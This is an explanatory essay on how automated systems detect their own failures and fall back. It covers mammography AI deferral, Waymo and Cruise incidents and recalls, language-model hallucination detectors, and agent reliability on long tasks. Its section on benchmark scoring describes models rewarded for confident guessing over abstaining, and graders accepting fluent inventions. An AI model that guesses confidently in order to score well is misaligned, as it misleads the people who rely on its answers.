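Radiologists are a useful fallback in mammography partly because they raise fewer false alarms. In a comparison reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), they recalled 7.2% of women having standard digital mammograms, while an AI recalled 14% or 41.8%, depending on its threshold. At the threshold where it recalled 41.8%, the AI found more of the cancers than the radiologists did, so deferring to a radiologist could mean missing some.

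If a system defers a share *r* of its cases, and on those cases the AI would be right with probability *a* and the doctor with probability *h*, then overall accuracy changes by

*r*(*h* − *a*).

Deferral raises the error rate whenever *h* is lower than *a*, even if the AI has correctly identified the cases it finds hardest.

This is a real possibility in general diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. Suppose the system deferred the 20 of 100 such cases it was least sure of, and physicians got the same 36% of those right.

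| AI's 17 errors among the deferred cases | AI would get right, of 20 | Physicians get right, of 20 | Total right after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (about what chance would give) | 17 | 7 | 73 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 80 |
| 13 | 7 | 7 | 83 |
| 17 | 3 | 7 | 87 |

A detector that deferred 10 of the 17 errors would do far better than chance, yet the error rate would rise from 17% to 20%. The detector would have to defer about 13 of the errors just to keep the rate at 17%. Physicians might score below 36% on the deferred cases if what makes a case hard for the AI also makes it hard for them, or above 36% if their weaknesses differ from the AI's. Average scores don't show which is true, so a hospital would need to compare physicians and the AI on the deferred cases themselves.

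The simulation also leaves out much of medical practice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI asks questions and orders tests, and a language model reveals the findings. The language model makes up a plausible result for any test that the original article did not mention. The published patients all had something to diagnose, so these cases cannot measure how often the AI would find disease in a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

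The physicians in the comparison were generalists. A hospital could instead send a deferred case to a specialist or order another test. For cases this hard, either might be a better fallback than a general physician with the same information as the AI.

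## Driverless cars: stopping too often and failing to stop

A car in traffic may need a fallback within seconds, whereas a mammogram can wait a day for a doctor. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so the car itself has to detect a problem and get to safety.

The engineering body SAE International defines the usual terms in its standard J3016. At Level 3 of driving automation, a person in the car must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's taxis, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD) and carries out its own fallback. The fallback ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The car might stop in its lane, pull over or return to a depot, depending on what has gone wrong. Some risk remains, since a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard.

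Some edges of the operational design domain (ODD) are easy to detect. A map shows whether a road is inside the service area, and the company can pause its service before a storm. The car has to detect other edges through its sensors and software, for example by judging whether a row of cones closes a lane.

Before ending a trip early, a car can use remote assistance. It sends a question to staff elsewhere, who advise it while it continues to do the driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who calls such cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous because people do so much behind the scenes.

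### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull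 over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

This explanation comes from the company, and there may have been a second cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have delayed some requests.

If Waymo is right, most of these cars were still within their competence envelope, because they recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them. The requests would then have been mostly false alarms, which do little harm when someone answers in a few seconds.

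### Many cars triggering at once

A backlog can form quickly. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes, and ten people answer their requests.

| Crossings that prompt a request | Time to answer one | Cars stopped | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 30 seconds | About 8 | About half a minute |
| 1 in 10 | 30 seconds | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 60 seconds | 400 | 40 minutes |

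In the second row, the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, but 600 moving cars would send 30. The queue therefore grows until 200 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute. At 20 answers a minute, each stopped car waits 10 minutes. Halving the share of crossings that prompt a request almost eliminates the queue.

Normally, cars need help for unrelated reasons at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. During a power cut, hundreds of cars need help from that staff at once. This is a common-cause failure of the fallback, and testing one car at a time would not reveal it.

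The real situation is worse than the example because stopped cars get in one another's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may need to free certain cars before others. That is difficult if the cars and their remote helpers treat each case as independent.

Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars more context about regional outages, presumably so that they need human input less often. But fewer requests for input also mean fewer chances for a person to stop a car that has misjudged an intersection.

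California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars and require any already inside to leave. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should help with a local fire, but it would help less in another outage like San Francisco's, because a car that is waiting for an answer or has lost its connection may not be able to leave.

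### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly made the opposite mistake and kept driving where they should have stopped or turned away.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
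| 1 October to 9 November | Freeways | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, near San Francisco | A car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic |

The first two rows come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

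These causes need different remedies. If a car does not recognise a construction zone, a check on its perception might help, such as comparing what the cameras detect with a list of planned closures. If the car recognises the zone but gives priority to another hazard, the fault lies in how it weighs the two, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would not detect it.

The recall report does not mention any monitor that detected the entries as they happened, and one passenger's account suggests that none worked. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade says the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A car that had detected a problem should have slowed down. Either there was no alarm or the alarm had no useful effect on the driving. If there was no alarm, this would be a case of silent competence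 loss.

The incident on Interstate 280 is harder to interpret. Potter explains in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that officers were holding traffic while they cleared debris. Video shows the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitating, and later rejoining the line. The car may have hesitated because its system was uncertain about the situation, or only because an officer had closed the gap.

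Also in early November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson calls the operations an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite corrections Waymo had made after May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The company says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

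### What the recalls changed

The spring recall covered 3,871 cars. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

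Slowing down for possible construction is a sensible partial reversion, since it does little harm if there is none. But it relies on the car detecting signs of construction, which is the ability that had failed. A list of planned closures does not depend on that ability, although it will not include a lane that police closed two minutes ago.

The engineer Philip Koopman had already argued in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, that this was the company's third safety problem for which a quick fix had proved inadequate. The autumn incidents support that view, but the new software may still have prevented other entries. A fair test would compare entries per freeway mile before and after the update.

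The second recall, in November, covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. This narrows the ODD instead of improving the detector. The restriction is much more reliable, because the car can use a map to identify freeways, but it also rules out the freeway trips that would have gone well.

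Waymo had used the same approach for floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. The detector worked, but the response was too weak. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy.

### Setting off again too soon

Two other recalls concern cars that responded correctly at first. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights were off. The company updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations regulators are now examining came after the update.

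The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked its view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

As with the A330's guidance bars, the system needs a rule for when to end a reversion. Losing sight of an officer doesn't show that the officer has left, so the car should keep obeying the instruction to stop. But a car that waits until it is certain may never move, and a fleet of such cars would block the streets much as driverless cars did in San Francisco.

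### Cruise: when pulling over caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. It moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath, and she was seriously injured.

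The trigger had worked, since the software detected a collision and began a fallback. But it chose the fallback based on what had been hit and where, and it had got this wrong. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is in the way, so it depends on locating the pedestrian correctly. Staying still does not, so, like direct law on an Airbus, it depends less on the part of the system that may have failed.

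A rough calculation supports staying still. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the probability that nobody is underneath is above 99.99%. The balance could be different on a freeway, where a stationary car might cause another serious crash.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar collision. The company lost its permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator, according to the California Assembly.

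### What 82% fewer injury crashes can show

Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes, which implies about 1,026 (841 / 0.82) for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars.

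Those numbers are too large for the gap to be luck. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. This is good evidence that the whole system, including its remote staff and fallbacks, is safer than human drivers on the roads where it has mostly driven.

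An average can still hide a dangerous setting. Suppose a car has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, where it drives 95% of its miles, but twice as many on freeways. If human drivers crash equally often in both places, its overall rate as a share of theirs is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195,

which is a reduction of about 80%. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars crash this often on freeways, but the overall figure could not rule it out. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so they probably account for a small share of the total.

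The average also counts only crashes, so it would not reflect the cars that blocked streets during the power cut or those that drove through construction zones without hitting anyone. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are weak evidence that entering one is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a collision would be 24% per entry.

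Nor does a crash rate reveal how well the car detects its own failures. Compare two invented cars:

| | Loses competence | Share detected in time | Undetected failures | If detection stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Once in 100,000 miles | 99% | One in 10 million miles | One in 100,000 miles |
| Car B | Once in a million miles | 90% | One in 10 million miles | One in a million miles |

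Both cars would have the same safety record until they met conditions in which their detectors failed. Car A would then have 100 times as many undetected failures as before, and Car B ten times as many. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how often each car lost competence and how often it detected the loss, as well as how often it crashed.

Reimer adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so some of those miles were driven by versions that may no longer be in use. Even for a single version, rare failures would be as hard to measure as they are on airliners. If it drove 271 million miles without one kind of failure, we could conclude only that this failure probably happens less than once in about 90 million miles.

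The crash average and California's order are therefore compatible. The average supports letting the cars continue on city streets, where they still give more than half a million rides a week. The repeated entries are more direct evidence about freeway construction zones, and they justify keeping the cars away from workers there until Waymo can show that its cars detect closures in time.

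## Language models: detecting invented answers

Nobody has a map of the questions that a language model answers badly, whereas Waymo could use a map of freeways to take its cars off them. Language models write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their false statements are as fluent as their true ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers.

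People often call any false claim by a language model a hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrower term *confabulation* for a fluent claim that is both false and arbitrary, meaning that the model might answer differently if asked again. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets may sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. A model that repeats a common misconception every time is also wrong, but its error is not arbitrary, and this difference largely determines which detectors can work.

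### Why familiar questions get invented answers

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares an input with the training data. That makes some sense for a classifier trained on ten classes of photograph. But a large language model is trained on much of the internet, so nearly every question resembles something it has seen. A question about Albert Einstein's date of birth looks much like one about a village doctor's. Whether the model can answer correctly depends on how often the answer appeared in the training text, and the wording of the question gives little sign of that.

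Kalai and colleagues proved that a model will invent some answers even if its training text contains no errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and the model's own probabilities decide which to accept. If this misclassifies a share *m* of the statements, then the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

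where *V* is the number of valid answers, *E* the number of plausible wrong ones, and *δ* a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. It cannot separate the true date from the false ones, so *m* is 0.5. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

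For facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times. The proof covers only the first stage of training, so it explains where invented answers come from but doesn't show whether later training, which aims to make the model helpful and truthful, can remove them.

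The sensor units on an Airbus send a validity flag with each reading, but a language model's sentences come with no such flag. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a language model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. The model produces true and invented dates by the same process, so a monitor has to look for other signs of error.

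### Five places to look for a sign

The most direct signal is the probability the model gave to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This penalizes long answers, since six tokens at 80% each give 26% and twelve give 7%, so researchers usually average over the answer's length. Different wordings of the same answer are a harder problem. A model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which makes each look doubtful although they all mean the same thing.

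A user can also ask the model how sure it is. In a variant called *P*(True), the system shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was often too high. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this overconfidence is especially severe on rare subjects and unfamiliar inputs, where an accurate estimate would be most useful.

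Checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly requires no such self-assessment. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so asking again can produce a different answer. If the model has little basis for any particular answer, its answers should vary.

Other detectors read the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers its layers compute while processing text. Researchers collect activations from questions with known answers and train a small classifier to predict whether the model will be right. This method is fast because the model answers only once. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the training questions have to resemble those users will ask.

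Finally, a system can check an answer against sources. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from an approved set of documents and can decline to answer if they contain nothing relevant. Only this one of the five signals uses outside evidence, although a model usually still has to read the documents correctly.

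### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main tests.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
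3. The system calculates the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, the probability *p* of a group is its share of the answers. In bits, the semantic entropy is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question fall into three groups: five give KRAS G12C, three give KRAS G12D and two give another protein, EGFR. The semantic entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.49 bits. The table compares this with two other hypothetical sets of answers.

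| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does sotorasib target? | 5 KRAS G12C, 3 KRAS G12D, 2 EGFR | 1.49 bits | Right |
| Which country's national music is fado? | 10 Portugal | 0 | Right |
| Which human structure is visible from the Moon? | 10 the Great Wall of China | 0 | Wrong |

If the wording differed every time, a method that treated each wording as a separate answer would give all three questions the same score, log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Semantic entropy correctly separates the first two, but it gives the false answer about the Great Wall the same score as the true answer about fado, so no threshold could reject one and accept the other.

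This can happen even when the model is not perfectly consistent. If it gives the same false answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Semantic entropy flags the whole question, so in the first row, a system that abstained would also withhold the correct answer. The grouping of answers can also cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the method treated these as different meanings, although either would probably have satisfied the person asking.

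### Results from 2024 to 2026

The original tests of semantic entropy used open models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic. Across 30 combinations of model and subject, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. *P*(True), a classifier trained on activations, and entropy based on wording scored between 0.687 and 0.698. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

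Farquhar and colleagues also applied semantic entropy to biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They split the text into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 produce new answers. Semantic entropy again did better overall than asking the model whether a claim was true.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler agreement check on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. The scores they report imply these results for every 100 questions:

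| Model | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Right answers, without and with the check | Reduction in wrong answers | Reduction in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28, 9 | 71, 61 | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44, 14 | 49, 42 | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47, 15 | 49, 36 | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30, 20 | 37, 34 | 33% | 8% |

For three of the models, comparing just two samples removed about two-thirds of the errors. The rest got through because the model judged its two answers consistent. A quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong even with the check. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited least, perhaps because it already declined a third of the questions without the check. If its answers to those questions would have varied, the errors that remained were mostly consistent ones, which the check misses.

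Agreement is a much poorer guide to whether a question has an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on ten fairly small open models, using questions that were unanswerable, for example because a necessary document had been removed. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A model may repeat the same unfounded answer every time, and ten replies of "I don't know" also agree with one another. An activation classifier called HaMI scored 0.75 to 0.92.

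HaMI was less reliable on new subjects. In eight of 24 comparisons on two question sets it had not been trained on, it was worse at deciding when to abstain than the models' default preference.

Terven and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate checker they trained to predict whether answers from the open model Qwen3-14B were right. They compared it with a calibrated *P*(True) filter on trivia questions. The share of questions the system answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with four or five wrong ones in both cases.

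They then applied the checker, without adjusting it, to questions people had typed into Google. Under a scoring rule that penalised errors, it did worse than a system that never answered. Its scores were no longer a safe basis for a trigger, even though both collections consisted of short factual questions in English.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Developers could also train models to abstain more often, but most benchmarks discourage this. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On the others, a right answer typically earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it made far more errors and was wrong more than three-quarters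 of the time.

The proposed remedy is to subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and state the penalty in the question. By Chow's rule, the model should then answer only when its chance of being right is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% when *L* is 3.

The experiment with four models supports part of this argument. Under ordinary scoring, the agreement check lowered every model's score because it removed some right answers and got no credit for avoiding wrong ones. A developer who wants a high leaderboard rank therefore has a reason not to use such a check today. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

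It is less clear that better scoring would produce models that abstain at the right time. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. Terven and colleagues tried to train the behaviour directly, rewarding right answers and penalising errors in 12 training runs, and found no consistent gain from the changes they tested. Each run used only 504 questions and one modest model, so a large developer might well succeed.

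Models are also pushed to guess by pressures other than benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, and that language models used as graders can mark fluent inventions as correct. Penalizing errors does little if the grader misses them. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how costly a mistake would be, and that a choice between answering and abstaining leaves out replies such as "I would guess". Their account of the incentive is convincing, but it is uncertain how much new scoring rules would help.

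### A late and weak push to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues looked inside models for the cause of unfounded answers. Before writing its first token, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write. The researchers took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The sign of the difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

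The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal state contained information that something was missing. They still preferred to answer about 30% of these questions.

The difference is a sum of contributions from the model's components. To find the important ones, the researchers gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They repeated the training with a general pressure to open the gates, and then with a pressure to close them. Components whose gates resisted the pressure mattered to the decision to answer or abstain. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The ones that pushed towards abstaining tended to act in later layers than the ones that pushed towards answering, and were often too weak to reverse the result.

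Strengthening the abstaining components had the same effect as moving a threshold. The model gave unfounded answers to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but needlessly refused 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%.

A small network trained on the separate contributions did better, because adding them into one number discards information. It cut needless refusals to 12.7%. Judging from the reported accuracy, unfounded answers also fell, to about 25%. On new collections of questions, the accuracy gain shrank from 12.2 to 6.9 percentage points. Adapting the method to two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, also gave gains.

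These tests use questions that have no answer. If a model has firmly learned a wrong date, it may produce no push towards abstaining, and such a network would then have nothing to detect.

### Forcing a model to abstain

A system can also block answers from outside the model. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate from three measurements, each between 0 and 1: agreement among three answers (*A*), stability when the question is reworded (*P*), and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents (*C*). The gate blocks the answer if

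1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55.

The test used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. The gate allowed all the correct answers to the ten answerable questions. In another ten, two documents contradicted each other, so the model should have abstained. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to pick one document and stick to it, and the gate missed seven of the ten.

The missed cases passed because *A* was at least 0.67, *P* at least 0.46 and *C* at least 0.26. Even an answer with all three minimum values would score 1 − 1.39/3 = 0.54, just low enough to pass. Like the agreement checks, the source check also failed, because the answer appeared in one of the documents.

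Instructing the same two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, without the gate, stopped all the unfounded answers, but each model also refused one of the ten answerable questions. Combining the instruction with the gate gave 96–98% accuracy across the three models, though these two still made the same refusal. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often the models refuse answerable questions, since one refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

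### Easy questions that models sometimes fail

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail on easy questions, but their failures are hard to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One task was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try.

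*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains the stricter measure, under which a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on single tries and passing 92.4% of families.

If Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the families. Its errors must therefore cluster. If the 2.2% of answers that were wrong all fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, about 29% of its answers in those families were wrong. Two invented patterns, both consistent with this figure, would have opposite consequences for a detector:

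| Within a failed family | Ten repeated answers to one prompt | What an agreement check would do |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt goes wrong 29% of the time | Disagree 97% of the time | Flag nearly every prompt on which errors occur |
| One prompt goes wrong almost every time, in the same way | Nearly always agree | Miss almost every error |

In the first pattern, the system might not need a fallback, because the most common of the ten answers would usually be right. The check would also raise few false alarms elsewhere, because a model that is right every time gives consistent answers. In the second pattern, comparing the four variants would not help much either, because they can have different correct answers.

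The five best models solved every family at least some of the time, which favours the first pattern. Errors in reading pictures may be more persistent. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%) among the causes. On another visual test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16% of the items in each of three runs, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer each time. Different models often fail a visual task for the same reason, according to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), so a second model may not expose the error.

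Rewording a question can reveal some errors that repeating it misses. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) classes a model's ability on a question as reliable if it gets every rewording right, brittle if it gets some right and absent if it gets none right. A monitor without the correct answers could detect many brittle cases, because the answers to equivalent questions should match. It could not distinguish a reliable case from an absent one if the model gave the same wrong answer to every rewording. Rewording a question about an image also leaves the image unchanged, so a model that has miscounted the mugs in it may well miscount them again.

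Handing these questions to a person would help only if the detector were fairly selective. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. In the first pattern, Astra would be right on only about 71% of the flagged prompts, so a person would probably do better. But if the detector flagged prompts at random, people would make about four times as many errors on them as Astra.

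## Language-model agents: noticing failure during long tasks

A language-model agent takes actions itself, whereas a person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or changing a booking, reads the result, and chooses the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

Errors in a long task can build on one another. If an agent misreads a bug report at step 10, it may spend the next 90 steps fixing the wrong thing. The agent's output also becomes part of its later input, so if it wrongly notes that a database is backed up, it has no particular reason to doubt the note later. Some actions are also irreversible. If the agent deletes that database at step 40, even an accurate alarm at step 41 is too late to prevent the loss.

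### Reliability over 100 steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *s*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Real agents can do better than this because they repair some of their errors. A coding agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message and tries again. If the agent repairs a share *c* of its errors, its chance of success becomes

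(1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

| Steps right first time | Success over 100 steps, no repairs | Half of errors repaired | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors leaves fewer errors than one that gets 99% right and repairs none. But the errors that remain are the ones the agent did not notice, often because they produced no error message. A monitor therefore has to find errors that the agent's own checks have already missed.

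Even the second formula is too simple. Repairs take extra steps, and an unnoticed error makes later errors more likely and harder to undo.

### Task length as a boundary

A developer might try to define an agent's competence envelope by task length, and give longer tasks to a person. The best-known measure of this kind is the *50% time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

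A time horizon is a statistical boundary that does not identify which attempts will fail. If failures arrived at a constant rate per hour of human work, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would still fail 16% of seven-hour tasks and complete 25% of 54-hour ones. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than about 23 minutes. Any cut-off on task length would either let many failures through or hand back a lot of work the agent could have done.

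Real failures do not follow such a smooth curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, although difficulty rose with length outside that range. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be 12 or 62 hours, though the estimated rate of growth would hardly change.

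The boundary also depends on the kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons at 80% success and reports that estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are partly extrapolations, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a gap this large suggests that the horizon on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the horizon on another.

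### Agents' predictions of their own success

A trigger therefore needs evidence from the particular run. One possible source is the model's own estimate of whether it will succeed at the whole task, similar to the confidence that chatbots state for single answers.

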